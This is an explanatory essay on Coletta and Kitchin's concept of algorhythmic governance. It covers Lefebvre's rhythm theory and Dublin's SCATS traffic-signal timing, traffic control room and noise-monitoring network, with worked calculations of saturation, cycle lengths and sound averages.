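# Coletta and Kitchin's "Algorhythmic governance": how sensors and algorithms regulate the rhythms of a city

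## The article and the theory behind it

Algorhythmic governance is a term from urban studies for the use of code and data to measure and regulate the rhythms of city life, such as the changing of traffic lights or the daily rise and fall of street noise. The idea began as a criticism of existing research. Scholars had written a good deal about how smart city technology (networked sensors, control rooms, live maps and the software that connects them) was changing urban space and people's movement through it, but Coletta and Kitchin (2016) argued in *Algorhythmic governance* that this work had paid little attention to the technology's effects on time.

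Engineers have controlled city utilities and transport in real time since the 1950s. According to Coletta and Kitchin, such control now reaches further because the Internet of Things (physical devices such as sensors, meters and signals that send or receive data over a network) puts computation into the streets.

The gap in earlier research was one of emphasis, as Coletta and Kitchin partly admit by listing exceptions, including an earlier article by Kitchin on the "real-time city". Other researchers had already applied the same theory of rhythm to energy demand and financial markets. It was still reasonable to want a study of how a city government's software sets the pace of its streets.

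### Where the article came from

Claudio Coletta and Rob Kitchin were both at the National University of Ireland Maynooth, where Kitchin led a project called The Programmable City. It started in June 2013 with 2.3 million euros from the European Research Council, according to *An expedition into the programmable city*, a notice on CORDIS, the European Union's research portal. Working mainly in Dublin and Boston, the researchers asked how people turn a city into software and data, and how the software and data then change the city. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* lists "algorhythms" among the project's key conceptual advances.

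The team worked closely with the people it studied. The Programmable City's *Introducing the ERC-funded Programmable City Project* describes researchers who advised Dublin's four local authorities, attended monthly steering meetings on the city's smart city programme and built the Dublin Dashboard, a public website of live city data. These ties presumably helped the team gain access to a control room that admits only selected staff. They also mean that Coletta and Kitchin were writing about officials whom their own project advised, and that the project built one of the public channels they describe.

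The concept seems to have started with sensors. Coletta (2016) outlined it in *Algorhythmic governance*, an abstract for a conference session on 1 September 2016, with the example of devices in Dublin that monitor sound and air quality. He focused on how often such a device captures data, since that setting affects what counts as signal and what counts as noise, and he did not mention traffic lights. In the joint working paper, which appeared on 17 November, traffic management was the first of two cases and air quality was only a supporting remark. Coletta and Kitchin had written the paper for "Algorithms in Culture", a workshop at the University of California, Berkeley, on 1 and 2 December 2016. The journal *Big Data and Society* published the article in 2017, in a special section named after the workshop.

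The working paper combines observation with interviews. One author spent time in Dublin's traffic control room, watching the system and the people who run it. The noise case relies on interviews with the system's developers and people who use its data, rather than observation. For both cases, Coletta and Kitchin drew on a larger set of 77 interviews with city workers and others involved in Dublin's smart city schemes. They do not say how many of the 77 concerned traffic or noise, or how long the observer stayed in the control room, and they quote only seven or eight people. One of those quoted, a start-up entrepreneur, supplied the title's metaphor by describing a smart city as one that lets people understand its "heartbeat".

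### Lefebvre's rhythms

The theory of rhythm comes from the French philosopher and sociologist Henri Lefebvre. His book on rhythmanalysis, the study of everyday life through its repeated patterns in time and place, came out in 1992, after his death. It starts from the general claim that there is a rhythm wherever a place, a time and some expenditure of energy come together, whether in a market square or a kitchen.

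Lefebvre distinguished cyclical from linear repetition. Cyclical repetition comes from nature, as with day and night or the seasons. Linear repetition comes from social practices that impose a structure, such as clock time and timetables. The two constantly interact. A school bell rings at the same minute in June and December, but in December some children walk to school in the dark. Borch, Bondo Hansen and Lange (2015), who applied Lefebvre to financial trading in *Markets, Bodies, Rhythms*, read him as taking the gloomy view that in modern societies the linear time of industry usually colonises the cyclical time of living things.

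Lefebvre uses the term eurhythmia for rhythms that fit together stably, and arrhythmia for rhythms that fall out of step and disrupt one another. A city always has many rhythms at once, and they differ enormously in length. A manager at a large company told the Dublin researchers that the city's heartbeat was thirty years, because it takes that long to conceive and build a bridge there. The same manager said that homelessness could worsen or ease from one month to the next.

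Coletta and Kitchin also use the idea of the refrain, which comes from the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. A refrain is a repeated pattern that makes a place or process familiar enough for people to manage. Birdsong is the usual example. A bird marks out its territory with a song, other birds take it up, and each performance is new but recognisably the same song.

Lefebvre's most useful point for the article is that no repetition is ever perfectly identical, because something new and unforeseen always gets into it. The second occurrence happens in a place that the first has already altered. A traffic light may turn green at exactly the same interval all morning and the queue may still be different each time, since it depends partly on how many cars the last green let through. On this view, eurhythmia takes continual work, because anyone who wants to hold a rhythm steady has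 to keep adjusting it, and every adjustment gives other people something new to react to.

Lefebvre also tied rhythm to measure, and measure to law and obligation. A bus timetable, for example, is both a description of when buses leave and an order to their drivers. This connection was useful to Coletta and Kitchin, who were interested in government, because measuring a rhythm is already a step towards regulating it.

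### Miyazaki's algorhythm and the crash of 1990

The word "algorhythmic" also comes from media theory. Shintaro Miyazaki recounts in *Algorhythmics* that he joined "algorithm" to "rhythm" to name the timing effects of computation. An algorithm on paper is a finite list of steps and takes no time. When a machine runs it, current moves through circuits, each step has a duration, and the steps form a pattern that an instrument can detect.

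Miyazaki made such patterns audible with a coil of wire, an amplifier and a loudspeaker. The coil picks up faint electromagnetic waves near a laptop's processor, and the loudspeaker buzzes when somebody moves the mouse or opens a window. From the late 1940s to the early 1960s, engineers similarly wired loudspeakers to mainframe computers to get feedback from otherwise silent machines. With the programmer Michael Chinen, Miyazaki also turned several sorting algorithms into sound. Bubble sort and merge sort put the same numbers into the same order, but their rhythms sound different.

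People mostly don't notice these timings until something breaks. Miyazaki's example is the crash of AT&T's long-distance telephone network in North America on 15 January 1990. AT&T had installed new software with a small programming mistake on its line-switching computers, which direct calls across the country. One station went offline, for unknown reasons, and sent a "go offline now" message to all its neighbours. The neighbours then had to update their routing maps, which hold the paths that calls can take, and during that update the faulty code triggered an automatic shutdown. After four to six seconds they came back and contacted their own neighbours, which had to update their maps in turn and also crashed. This cycle continued across the whole network for nearly nine hours.

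The damage came from a pause of a few seconds that kept recurring, in what Miyazaki describes as a sort of stuttering. A single pause at one station would hardly have mattered. An engineer would probably call the recurring pattern a cascading failure with a feedback loop, and Miyazaki also talks about feedback loops. Calling it a rhythm draws attention to how long things take and how often they recur, though it adds no new cause to the explanation. Someone checking one station's code line by line could easily miss that timing.

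### From one machine to a system of government

Coletta and Kitchin borrow the term "algorhythm" from Miyazaki and openly apply it at a larger scale. His algorhythms are mostly micro-events, too fast or too faint for human senses. A traffic light's cycle, by contrast, is slow enough for a pedestrian to time, and it depends on a processor as well as detectors in the road, staff who configure the software, official rules about minimum times, and people waiting to cross. Coletta and Kitchin treat a control room or a sensor network as a whole and ask how its devices, routines and people coordinate their timing, or fail to.

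Coletta and Kitchin argue, roughly, that a running program has its own timings, which in a city system help determine how often a sensor takes a reading and how soon anything happens as a result. Together, the readings reveal the city's rhythms, so the system is doing rhythmanalysis by computer. Software or officials then act on the results to bring the rhythms closer to a preferred pattern. People respond, which changes the next readings, and the system or its managers adjust again. In this way, the timing of machines becomes part of how a city governs.

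Coletta and Kitchin therefore define algorhythmic governance as the use of code and data to measure and regulate the rhythms of city life. Elsewhere in the working paper, they describe it as structured forms of knowledge that aim at eurhythmia, "a familiar, desired refrain". The two definitions differ slightly. A network that only records noise produces knowledge, but it regulates something only if one counts the policies that officials may later base on the recordings, as Coletta and Kitchin do. The second definition also doesn't specify who desires the refrain, the question with which studies of governmentality (Michel Foucault's term for the reasoning and techniques that make people governable) would normally begin.

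Researchers have used computers for rhythmanalysis. In *Rhythm, Rhythmanalysis and Algorithm-Analysis*, Henriques describes a study for the municipality of Amsterdam in which researchers divided the city into a grid of 500-metre squares and used large data sets to compare how each square changed over time. They wanted to help planners build trust and social cohesion. Henriques compares this study with a proposal called Google Urbanism, which would use much the same techniques to make money from people's presence in public places. He gives up his earlier hope that rhythm was a progressive tool in itself.

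Coletta and Kitchin described their findings differently in the two versions of *Algorhythmic governance*. In the working paper's abstract, they wrote that smart city technologies undertake "rhythm-work" and referred to "three distinct forms" of algorhythmic governance. In the published abstract, they wrote of "rhythm-making" and "distinct forms", without a number. "Rhythm-making" matches the body of the working paper, where "making" was already the more common word. It is also the stronger claim, since merely recording a rhythm can count as working on it.

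The second change suits the evidence better, whatever the reason for it. The forms differ in how far the system adapts, how quickly it acts and what part people play. A person may decide (in the loop), supervise with the power to override (on the loop), or take no part (off the loop). Two Dublin cases can illustrate two of the forms. The working paper has no case study of the third, with humans off the loop, and gives only passing examples such as automated fines and military drones.

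### What happens to the body

Lefebvre's rhythmanalyst was a person who would first listen to his own body, use it as a metronome, and learn from it to recognise the rhythms outside. Lefebvre liked to study a street from a window or a balcony, because he thought an analyst must first feel a rhythm from within and then step back from it. Software such as SCATS, which times Dublin's traffic lights, cannot do rhythmanalysis in that sense.

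Borch and colleagues had run into the same difficulty in finance. In high-frequency trading, programs execute orders in millionths or billionths of a second. At the time, data took about 8.1 milliseconds to travel from Chicago to New York and back, while a blink takes 300 to 400. The programs look for patterns in one another's orders and try to anticipate them, which is rhythmic behaviour by Lefebvre's definition. But no human body takes part in the exchange or could sense it. Borch and colleagues therefore concluded that a method based on the body cannot fully account for this kind of market.

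They concluded that bodies still mattered. In the old trading pits, where brokers stood together and shouted their orders, traders had tried to merge with the rhythm of the market. The high-frequency traders they observed adapted to their own algorithms instead. These traders worked in shifts because the futures market was open 23 hours a day, carried phones that alerted them to anything abnormal, and broke off interviews to check. In a short companion piece, *Financial markets, algo-rhythms and cities*, Borch, Hansen and Lange add that traders align their sleep, meals and even toilet visits with the programs they are running.

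Coletta and Kitchin accept the objection and briefly extend it from trading programs to city sensors. In response, they widen the method. An analyst should study bodies and everyday life together with code and organisations, and should treat measures and cycles as products of this mixture. Lefebvre had been vague about technique, so they were free to use observation and interviews.

The concession may be bigger than it needed to be. Trading programs respond largely to other trading programs, at speeds nobody can feel, whereas traffic lights respond to drivers and pedestrians, who can feel how long they wait. If anything, Lefebvre's method should work better at a Dublin junction than on a stock exchange. One would therefore expect the researchers to have observed the junction in person, but the fieldwork they describe took place in the control room.

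Researchers tend to picture infrastructure as cables, roads and code that human bodies encounter or use from outside. In *Mediated Bodily Routines as Infrastructure in the Algorhythmic City* (2019), Seija Ridell, a media scholar at Tampere University in Finland, argues that people's repeated movements are part of the infrastructure itself. Algorithmic management of a city depends on residents who carry devices, generate data and respond to what the devices show them, and much of this happens through hand movements and commuting habits that people barely notice. Ridell cites Simone Tosoni's study of Milan's Cadorna station. According to Tosoni, travellers there stay in front of the advertising screens mainly because of the movement of all the other travellers.

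She thinks that scholars who apply the idea of the algorhythm to cities, including Coletta and Kitchin, refer to Lefebvre but do not yet account for the body as he understood it. Her criticism is fair to the working paper. Residents appear in it, pressing buttons at crossings and looking up bus times, but mainly as sources of input or users of data. The only person it quotes about their own journey to work is an administrator at the local authority.

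Ridell's article is theoretical and includes no fieldwork of her own, so it doesn't measure how much these routines affect any particular signal or sensor. If people's habits help keep a system working, though, a system tuned to those habits should work less well when people change them, which could be tested.

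## What observation showed in Dublin's traffic control room

Dublin's traffic control room is on the top floor of the city council's offices at Wood Quay and runs day and night. In 2016 it had nine main desks facing a wall of screens, with places for the supervisor, the police, Dublin Bus, the council's traffic systems staff and a reporter from AA Roadwatch, a traffic news service. During weekday rush hours, the radio station Dublin City FM broadcast from three smaller desks in a back corner, so the operators heard music and traffic bulletins as they worked.

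Coletta and Kitchin report that the control room received information from 380 cameras, 800 road sensors and about 1,000 transponders reporting bus positions. Members of the public also phoned or posted on social media. Most of the road sensors are induction loops, wire coils under the road surface that detect vehicles above them. The figure of 800 probably refers to junctions rather than single loops, since O'Connor, a council official, described more than 750 sites with sensors in each lane in the 2014 account *Dublin City Councils Traffic and Incident Management Centre Systems and Applications Upgrade*.

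The loops, the pedestrian buttons and the bus positions feed the software that times the lights. The video, phone calls and messages go to people, except for the video from a few cameras used as sensors in place of loops.

### How SCATS times a junction

The software is SCATS, the Sydney Coordinated Adaptive Traffic System, which road engineers in New South Wales developed in the early 1970s. Dublin began using it at 32 junctions in 1989. Nobody could work out its rules by watching the screens, so Coletta and Kitchin relied on two senior officials to explain them. The fullest description is *A Review of SCATS Operation and Deployment in Dublin* (2014) by McCann, another member of the council's staff.

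Coletta and Kitchin misleadingly describe a cycle as the waiting time at a junction. To traffic engineers, and in the brochure for SCATS, a cycle is the time a junction takes to run once through all its phases. A phase is the part of the cycle that serves one set of non-conflicting traffic movements. A driver whose phase gives 35 seconds of green in an 80-second cycle waits at most 45 seconds if the queue clears. The software adjusts the length of the cycle, its division among the phases (the split) and the time lag between one junction and the next (the offset).

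To set the split, SCATS first estimates how well the traffic used the last green light. Each loop registers the vehicles that cross it and the gaps between them, in seconds. Gaps are a better guide than the time a loop is covered, because a lorry covers it for longer than a car does. The software also records the average gap in each lane at the heaviest flow it has detected there, and updates this figure whenever it detects a heavier flow. McCann calls this self-calibration, since staff don't have to enter a starting value.

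From these figures the software calculates the degree of saturation (DS):

DS = (g − (T − n × t)) / g

Here g is the green time, T is the total of the gaps, n is the number of vehicles and t is the average gap at maximum flow. At maximum flow, the gaps would add up to n × t, so any gap time beyond that is wasted green time.

Suppose a light stays green for 30 seconds and 12 vehicles cross, with gaps that total 18 seconds. If the gap at maximum flow is one second, the vehicles needed only 12 seconds of gaps, so 6 seconds were wasted. The traffic used 24 of the 30 seconds, which gives a degree of saturation of 80%. The figure can exceed 100% when vehicles follow one another more closely than they did at the recorded maximum flow.

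SCATS then shifts green time towards the fuller approaches. McCann gives the example of a two-phase junction. The first phase has 56% of the cycle and a saturation of 82%, and the second has 44% and a saturation of 70%. The software predicts the saturations that would result from moving up to three percentage points of the cycle either way. Giving three more points to the first phase should produce saturations of 78% and 75%, the closest match available, so SCATS uses that split in the next cycle and then repeats the calculation.

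One of the Dublin officials described this as balancing "the competing demands at junctions". But SCATS balances how fully vehicles use their green time, regardless of how many people are in them. Pedestrians make requests by pushing a button, and the request is the same for one person as for a crowd of thirty. This gives some support to the criticism that traffic control favours cars. Pressing the button brings in a pedestrian phase and interrupts the main flow. If nobody requests a phase, the equipment at the junction can skip it.

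Staff can also weight the measurements. McCann describes a calibration factor that multiplies an approach's saturation before the software compares it with the others, so a setting of 80 makes the software treat a road as only 80% as full as it is. An observer watching the lights change could not tell how much of the change came from the traffic and how much from a setting an engineer had entered months earlier.

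### Linking junctions and helping buses

Neighbouring junctions can work together at busy hours and separately at quiet ones. SCATS organises them into small groups that always share a cycle. It can link two groups when traffic passes a threshold set by staff, or when their cycles come within ten seconds of each other. Engineers call this a marriage, and they call it a divorce when the conditions lapse and the groups separate. While the groups are linked, all their junctions run the same cycle, with offsets that let vehicles leaving one green light reach the next while it is green. This is a nearly literal example of what Coletta and Kitchin call eurhythmia.

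The software chooses between sets of offsets by a kind of vote. In McCann's example, detectors counted 1,250 vehicles an hour heading into the city and 810 heading out. SCATS multiplied these counts by weights that staff had entered for each plan. The morning plan, which favours inbound traffic, won with a score of 125,000, against 115,360 for a balanced plan. The balanced plan had a weight of 56 in both directions, and would have won on the same traffic with a weight of 61.

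A drawback of linking is that a minor junction has to run a cycle that suits its busier neighbours. As traffic dies down, the groups separate and respond more to local needs.

A separate program handles bus priority. It compares the buses' GPS positions with zones that staff have drawn on a map. If a bus is running late or buses are queuing, the program can instruct SCATS to hold a phase, call one up or change the split. It can then send a second instruction to limit the disturbance. Coletta and Kitchin note that helping buses sometimes causes congestion in the other phases.

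According to O'Connor, each bus sends its position every 20 seconds. A bus travelling at 30 kilometres an hour covers about 170 metres in that time, so the program may act on a position that is a block behind the bus. This illustrates Miyazaki's point that the timing of a computation has effects of its own.

SCATS adapts less at rush hour than one might expect. According to McCann, staff commonly used a schedule to fix the cycle time along main routes at peak hours, and they often locked or trimmed the splits as well. People had therefore set the cycle length on those routes in advance, although Coletta and Kitchin wrote that code "over-determined" the management of traffic.

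### Why staff kept the cycle short

The working paper gives a permitted range of 40 to 130 seconds for cycles, while McCann gives a usual maximum of 120. Coletta and Kitchin say that cycles rarely went below 60 or above 80 seconds in practice. That is probably too general, because the official they quote was talking about times of day "when it is not busy", and McCann's screenshots show cycles of 112 and 120 seconds.

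A long cycle helps heavy traffic because it loses less time to phase changes. Each change takes a few seconds while one stream clears the junction and the next starts moving. An 80-second cycle repeats 45 times an hour, and a 120-second cycle repeats 30 times. If the changes take 15 seconds in each cycle, they use more than 11 minutes of the hour at the shorter setting and 7.5 minutes at the longer one.

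Longer cycles make people on side roads wait longer. In Dublin, only main-road approaches could normally lengthen the cycle, and above a threshold the main road received all the extra time. The official gave the example of a 120-second cycle in which somebody on a side road might wait 80 seconds, which the official considered "a very long time". That leaves about 40 seconds for the side road's phase. With the same 40 seconds in an 80-second cycle, the longest wait would be only about 40 seconds. Lengthening the cycle from 80 to 120 seconds therefore doubles the longest wait and cuts the side road's time from 30 minutes in the hour to 20.

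Longer cycles also make pedestrians wait longer. If a crossing gets one 10-second phase per cycle, a person who just misses it waits 70 seconds in an 80-second cycle and 110 seconds in a 120-second one. For people who arrive at random, the average wait rises from about 31 seconds to about 50. Staff kept quiet-hour cycles to 80 seconds because they thought pedestrians and drivers on side roads would otherwise wait too long. Coletta and Kitchin call this a pragmatic evaluation and mention no study behind it. It was a judgement about how much waiting people should have to put up with, which SCATS could not derive from the loop data.

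### Overrides

Operators can change the timings while the system is running. O'Connor describes them watching for alarms and increasing or decreasing the splits to help traffic flow. But if an operator tries to set a red or green time below the safety minimum, SCATS rejects the change and restores the original setting.

The council's traffic systems staff enter those limits when they configure a junction. They follow the national Traffic Signs Manual and calculate where two streams of traffic could collide, which determines how long the junction must stay clear between phases. According to McCann, the central computer normally sets every timing except the safety timings, which the equipment at the junction applies. So the operators are "on the loop", as Coletta and Kitchin say, but when SCATS overrides them, it is applying limits that their colleagues entered.

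### Inside the room

*The Heartbeat of Fieldwork* (Coletta, 2021) gives a fuller account of the observation. On 11 November 2016, six days before the date on the working paper, Coletta was finishing an interview with the supervisor when the supervisor noticed something on a screen. A Luas tram, part of Dublin's light rail system, had stopped in the middle of a busy junction and was blocking traffic both ways. The supervisor called out a camera number to an operator across the room, who brought up the picture and considered overriding SCATS. Someone phoned the tram control centre. The radio presenter, who was about to read the traffic news, knew something was going on but left it out because it wasn't on the list of updates. The tram moved after what Coletta calls "a very long five minutes".

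It isn't clear whether anybody changed the lights. In the field note, the operator considers an override, while in the commentary that follows, Coletta describes the response as reaching SCATS "to change the phases". Even if the operator changed them, the blockage ended because the tram left.

The incident is better evidence of how staff detected trouble. O'Connor wrote in 2014 that they found incidents by watching the cameras or hearing from the public. The council hoped that INSIGHT, an EU-funded research project due to finish in September 2015, would detect incidents automatically from SCATS and bus data. Fourteen months after that date, a supervisor spotted this tram out of the corner of his eye. This suggests that detection still depended heavily on somebody looking at the right screen, though it doesn't prove that INSIGHT had failed.

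Coletta had also visited on Saturday 9 July, hoping to see how operators handled a major event, a Beyoncé concert. He found one operator and very little happening. A taxi driver phoned from a traffic jam to ask for help and reported that barriers were missing from roadworks at St Stephen's Green. The operator thought pedestrians had probably moved them to make a shortcut. She rang the road crew, got no answer and made a note to try again. She recognised the driver as a regular caller and thought he wanted to impress his passenger by getting the control centre to clear the road.

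Much of the work that Coletta describes does not involve retiming lights. For example, operators take calls about faults in the water supply, because the control room is open when other council offices are closed. One operator praised the radio station for its live information, then put its frequency on an electronic road sign so that more drivers would tune in. Those drivers might change their routes after a bulletin, and the loops would then detect the change in traffic.

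Coletta found the room quieter than the control rooms in earlier studies, where staff often talked aloud about what they were doing. He attributes the quiet to automation. The small staff may also be part of the reason, since the core team was only four operators and a supervisor, working in six-hour shifts.

Nobody approves each new split that SCATS makes, since that would mean hundreds of decisions a minute across the city. Operators deal with exceptions as they arise, and senior managers meet every two weeks to check whether the settings still work. When the paper says at one point that SCATS adjusts its timings "without human oversight", this fits with the idea of a human on the loop if it refers only to the individual adjustments.

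Observation was a good method here because a computer log would show an operator's change to a phase but miss the supervisor's glance at the screen and the unanswered call to the road crew. Coletta was already looking for rhythms, though, so the room illustrates the theory well without being an independent test of it. The project team had identified time as a theme when analysing earlier interviews, and an engineer's remarks about air sensors gave Coletta the idea of rhythm in February 2016, before either of his dated visits.

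The fieldwork also can't show whether SCATS improved the traffic. That would require comparing delays under SCATS with delays under another way of timing the same junctions. The council had useful material for this. It didn't store the camera footage, but its software kept past phase times and calculated estimated journey times every minute. The council could also run SCATS in a simulation of the city centre.

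Coletta and Kitchin include a chart of traffic through one junction phase, averaged over four months. Traffic peaks in the morning and late afternoon on weekdays, and in the early afternoon at weekends. People's working hours would produce much the same pattern under lights with fixed timings, so the chart is evidence that Dublin's traffic has a rhythm, but little evidence of how the software affected it. The SCATS brochure advertises an average cut of 28% in travel time, but this is a promotional figure for the product in general.

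Observations from one control room can't be generalized to others. Karen Hosie of Dublin City Council told fellow SCATS users that most local authorities in Ireland and the UK use SCOOT, a different adaptive system. Operators there may have different powers, and their software may divide signal time by different rules.

### Dublin's signals in 2026

Dublin still runs its traffic lights with SCATS. The council updated its public list of sites, *Traffic signals and SCATS sites locations DCC* (2026), in March 2026. Its *Traffic Volumes from SCATS Traffic Management System Jul-Dec 2025 DCC* describes a system Coletta and Kitchin would recognise, with loops in the road, pedestrian requests and software that times the phases. The network has grown, and Hosie's slides, which include traffic counts up to 2024, give a total of more than 980 sites.

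The slides also describe growing competition for time at the junctions, where there is "Not enough time in the SCATS Pie chart to satisfy everyone". According to Hosie, Irish traffic law doesn't let the council run a pedestrian crossing at the same time as vehicle traffic, which most other European cities can do, so most junctions need an extra phase. A 15-second pedestrian phase takes up nearly a fifth of an 80-second cycle. The council's policy now puts walking, cycling and public transport ahead of private cars, which means more separate phases and more seconds lost between them. Hosie says this makes it difficult to reconcile how SCATS balances a junction with what the city is trying to achieve.

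Some pedestrians may already be waiting less. A Dublin presentation to IMPACTS (2025), a meeting of city transport officials, lists a 17% reduction in pedestrian waiting at O'Connell Bridge among the outcomes of the city centre transport plan, but it is unclear whether this was measured or forecast. The plan also involves removing up to 60% of car traffic from the city core, so the figure can't isolate the effect of signal timing.

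By 2019, the council had also fitted 13 junctions with radar that detected cyclists and gave them more time to get through, according to Polis' *Dublin trials smart radar detectors to give cyclists longer at junctions*.

AI does not appear to set the timings. The council uses AI in other projects, some of them related to traffic. Smart Dublin's *City-Scale AI Enabling Data‑Driven Active Travel & Road Safety Decisions* describes a trial in which sensors count and classify road users and feed the data to a digital twin, a computer model of the streets that officials can use for monitoring and planning. In November 2026, The Irish Times' *The most valuable thing we can give people is time* reported on an AI flood-warning system that uses a decade of council data and can give up to 21 hours' notice.

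*Dublin unveils strategy for responsible AI adoption* (Andrews, 2026) reported in June that the council has a laboratory for its staff to test generative AI. The council is mainly looking for uses in office productivity, customer service and decision-making. An earlier interview, *Inside Dublin’s next phase of digital transformation* (Andrews, 2026), adds that the traffic systems count as critical infrastructure and carry heavier compliance duties, which may make the council slower to experiment with them.

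New South Wales, whose government owns SCATS, has gone further by testing AI detection of pedestrians at a crossing in Manly. NSW Government's *Wait less, walk safer* announced a second site in Parramatta for 2026, with infrared and optical cameras that would also detect vehicles and bicycles. Unlike a push button, such cameras could count the people waiting to cross.

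## What interviews showed about Dublin's noise sensors

The working paper's second case is Dublin's noise sensors. Unlike the detectors that supply data for the city's traffic lights, these sensors don't directly change anything in the street. Coletta and Kitchin call this a passive form of algorhythmic governance.

The network grew out of European law, though less directly than they suggest. The EU's Environmental Noise Directive of 2002 aims to reduce people's exposure to noise and to inform them about it. Ireland adopted it through regulations in 2006, which the government revised in 2018 and amended in 2021. Local authorities must produce noise maps and action plans every five years, according to Dublin City Council's *Background to Strategic Noise Maps and Noise Action Plans*.

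Coletta and Kitchin add that the council is obliged to measure noise. But a computer model can produce a noise map, and Dublin City Council's *Ambient Sound Monitoring Network Annual Report 2009* (2009) describes the sensors as a commitment under the local action plan. Dublin was the first Irish local authority to install such a network, seven years after the directive, so other councils had evidently managed without one.

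The 2009 report also noted that Ireland had binding limits for air pollution but none for general outdoor sound. The council instead used guidelines, and considered an average above 70 decibels by day or 55 at night undesirably high.

### From the microphone to the map

In 2016 there were sensors at 14 places in the city and about 40 across the wider Dublin area. A Dublin company, Sonitus Systems, ran the service under contract. In *Dublin City Noise*, McDonald, McManus and colleagues (2014) describe how the service worked. They came from Sonitus, the council and Trinity College Dublin.

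Each weatherproof unit measures sound continuously and reduces every five minutes of it to six numbers. One is an average, and the other five show how the sound level varied over the period. L10, for example, is the level the sound exceeded for 10% of the time, and L90 is the level it exceeded for 90%. The unit saves these numbers and sends them over the mobile phone network to an online database every 15 minutes. Software there checks for unusual patterns, calculates longer averages and updates a public website, where visitors can go from a monthly overview to single readings. A loud noise may therefore take 15 or 20 minutes to show up, and the council now describes the service as "near real-time".

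A company manager told Coletta and Kitchin that the city had "millions and millions of measurements", with six metrics recorded every five minutes for five years at a dozen points. This is correct, since one metric at one site gives 525,600 readings in five years, and six metrics at 12 sites give about 37.8 million. Power cuts and calibration checks would lower the real total by a few per cent. But the measurements cover only 6.3 million five-minute periods, all at a dozen places in a city of half a million people.

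The council relies on a model for everywhere else. According to Coletta and Kitchin, the model's inputs are the sensor readings, the surface and gradient of the roads, the number and speed of vehicles, the positions of buildings and barriers, and the shape of the land. Predictive software uses these data to produce noise maps for day and night. McDonald and colleagues, however, describe the sensor readings mainly as a way to check and refine the model.

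In 2009, such a check against the sensors showed that the model's figures were too high by an average of 1.6 decibels in the daytime and 4.4 at night, with one anomalous site excluded. A difference of 4.4 decibels means nearly three times as much sound energy. Officials put the error down partly to default traffic figures for suburban streets, which were least accurate at night, when they overstated the traffic.

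### The engineer's compromises

Coletta and Kitchin's main evidence on how people choose a measuring interval comes from a university engineer who worked on air pollution sensors, whom Coletta interviewed in February 2016. The engineer said that it takes time to find out whether a sensor works and that somebody has to decide how often to retrieve its data. Retrieving data every second gives plenty of information but also a lot of noise (meaningless fluctuation). Hourly data look "more normal" but can leave out something important.

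Coletta asked whether the choice also depended on the time of day in the city, such as morning, peak hours or evening. The engineer agreed, and added that higher resolution uses more battery power and that the more data the device keeps on its memory card, the more it has to transmit. The engineer called this "a whole series of compromises".

Coletta and Kitchin add that sending data over the mobile phone network becomes expensive over time, which encourages people to send less detail. The savings can be large, since a reading every second produces 300 times as much data as one every five minutes. Dublin was testing a low-power network that carries small amounts of data over long distances and suits cheap, battery-powered sensors.

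The engineer's practical remark about batteries surprised Coletta because it also had implications for knowledge. The battery and memory card limit the choice of interval, which in turn affects what counts as signal. In an earlier session, he and his colleagues had found eight kinds of time, from rush hours to the Christmas season, in the first paragraph of an interview transcript. After meeting the engineer, he went back to such interviews with rhythm in mind.

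The interview is weaker evidence about the sound network. McDonald and colleagues attribute some missing readings to brief power cuts. This suggests that the sound monitors ran on mains electricity, so battery life probably mattered less. The interval also works differently if a device listens continuously and stores a summary.

### Ten loud seconds

The entrepreneur who described the sound network to Coletta and Kitchin said that it averaged the sound every five minutes, or logged a reading every five minutes, as if these were the same. But an average always includes a ten-second noise, while a momentary reading every five minutes would miss it 29 times out of 30.

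McDonald and colleagues make clear that the units record LEQ, the steady level that would carry the same energy as the changing sound over the measurement period. Decibels are logarithmic, and each increase of 10 decibels means ten times the energy, so the software has to convert levels into energy before averaging them.

Suppose a street has a steady background of 55 decibels and a siren passes at 85 decibels for ten seconds. The siren has 1,000 times the energy of the background while it lasts. Over five minutes, or 300 seconds, the average is:

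LEQ = 10 × log₁₀[(10 × 10^8.5 + 290 × 10^5.5) / 300] ≈ 70.4 dB

A simple average of the decibel values would be only 56. The same siren gives an LEQ of 60.8 decibels over an hour and 55.5 over 24 hours. It appears as a 15-decibel spike on a chart of five-minute readings, but nobody would notice it on a chart of daily averages.

Software can combine twelve five-minute readings into an exact hourly average, but it cannot recover the spike from the hourly figure. Even a five-minute average of 70.4 could come from ten seconds of siren or five minutes of steady, heavy traffic. Other metrics, such as L05, the level exceeded for 5% of the time, help distinguish the two. The siren lasts only 3.3% of the period, so L05 stays at 55, whereas steady traffic would raise it to about 70.

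Noise maps commonly use LDEN, an average over day, evening and night that adds 5 decibels to evening levels and 10 to night levels. A lorry at three in the morning therefore counts as much as ten identical lorries at noon. The unit already includes a judgement about when people need quiet. This seems a better example than the battery of what Lefebvre meant by connecting measure with obligation.

Dublin City Council staff were already thinking about daily rhythm in 2009. Their monitor in Drumcondra recorded louder days but quieter nights than the one on Navan Road, although the two sites had similar LDEN values. The level in Drumcondra fell by 8.2 decibels at night. The council suggested that a large fall might make a place seem relatively quiet, while people who heard a smaller fall might feel that their area was always noisy, even if its nights were quieter. On Bull Island, wind and waves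 raised the average above the levels in some inland suburbs. For this reason, the staff insisted that the network measured sound, and that noise was a subjective evaluation.

### What the council did with the readings

Coletta and Kitchin count later noise policies as part of this governance, but they do not trace any policy from a sensor reading to its result. The entrepreneur they interviewed was clearly from the firm that supplied the system, since the interview refers to "our server" and "our customer". A supplier is a good source on how the equipment works but has an interest in saying that the data are useful.

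They could have followed the policy under which Dublin designated eight Quiet Areas in 2013, places the council undertakes to protect from further noise. The first was Blessington Street Basin, a small park and reservoir where a monitor had been recording for several years. McDonald and colleagues report that sound there exceeded 55 decibels only 19% of the time, and that such results, along with the park's central location, visual appeal and public use, reinforced the case for protecting it.

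The link between measurement and policy here is real but loose. The 19% comes from the year beginning in April 2013, so the council cannot have based a decision on it earlier that year. Two of the other nine monitored sites exceeded 55 decibels less often than the Basin did. Designating a quiet park protects the park but does not reduce noise on loud streets.

Readings can also show that a measure has not worked. By 2009 the city had removed nearly all lorries with five or more axles from the quays at North Wall and Custom House, yet sound levels there had not fallen significantly. Officials thought the remaining drivers had responded to the emptier road by going faster, and so cancelled the benefit. Coletta and Kitchin's theory predicts this kind of feedback.

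The current plan seems to rely more on modelling than on the sensors. The Action Planning Authority Working Group's *Dublin Agglomeration Noise Action Plan 2024-2028* (2025), produced jointly by six local authorities, lists 11 priority areas in the city, seven for road noise and four for rail. The authorities chose these areas using modelled maps and population figures. They also used modelled exposure to estimate that road noise highly annoys about 41,000 people in the city.

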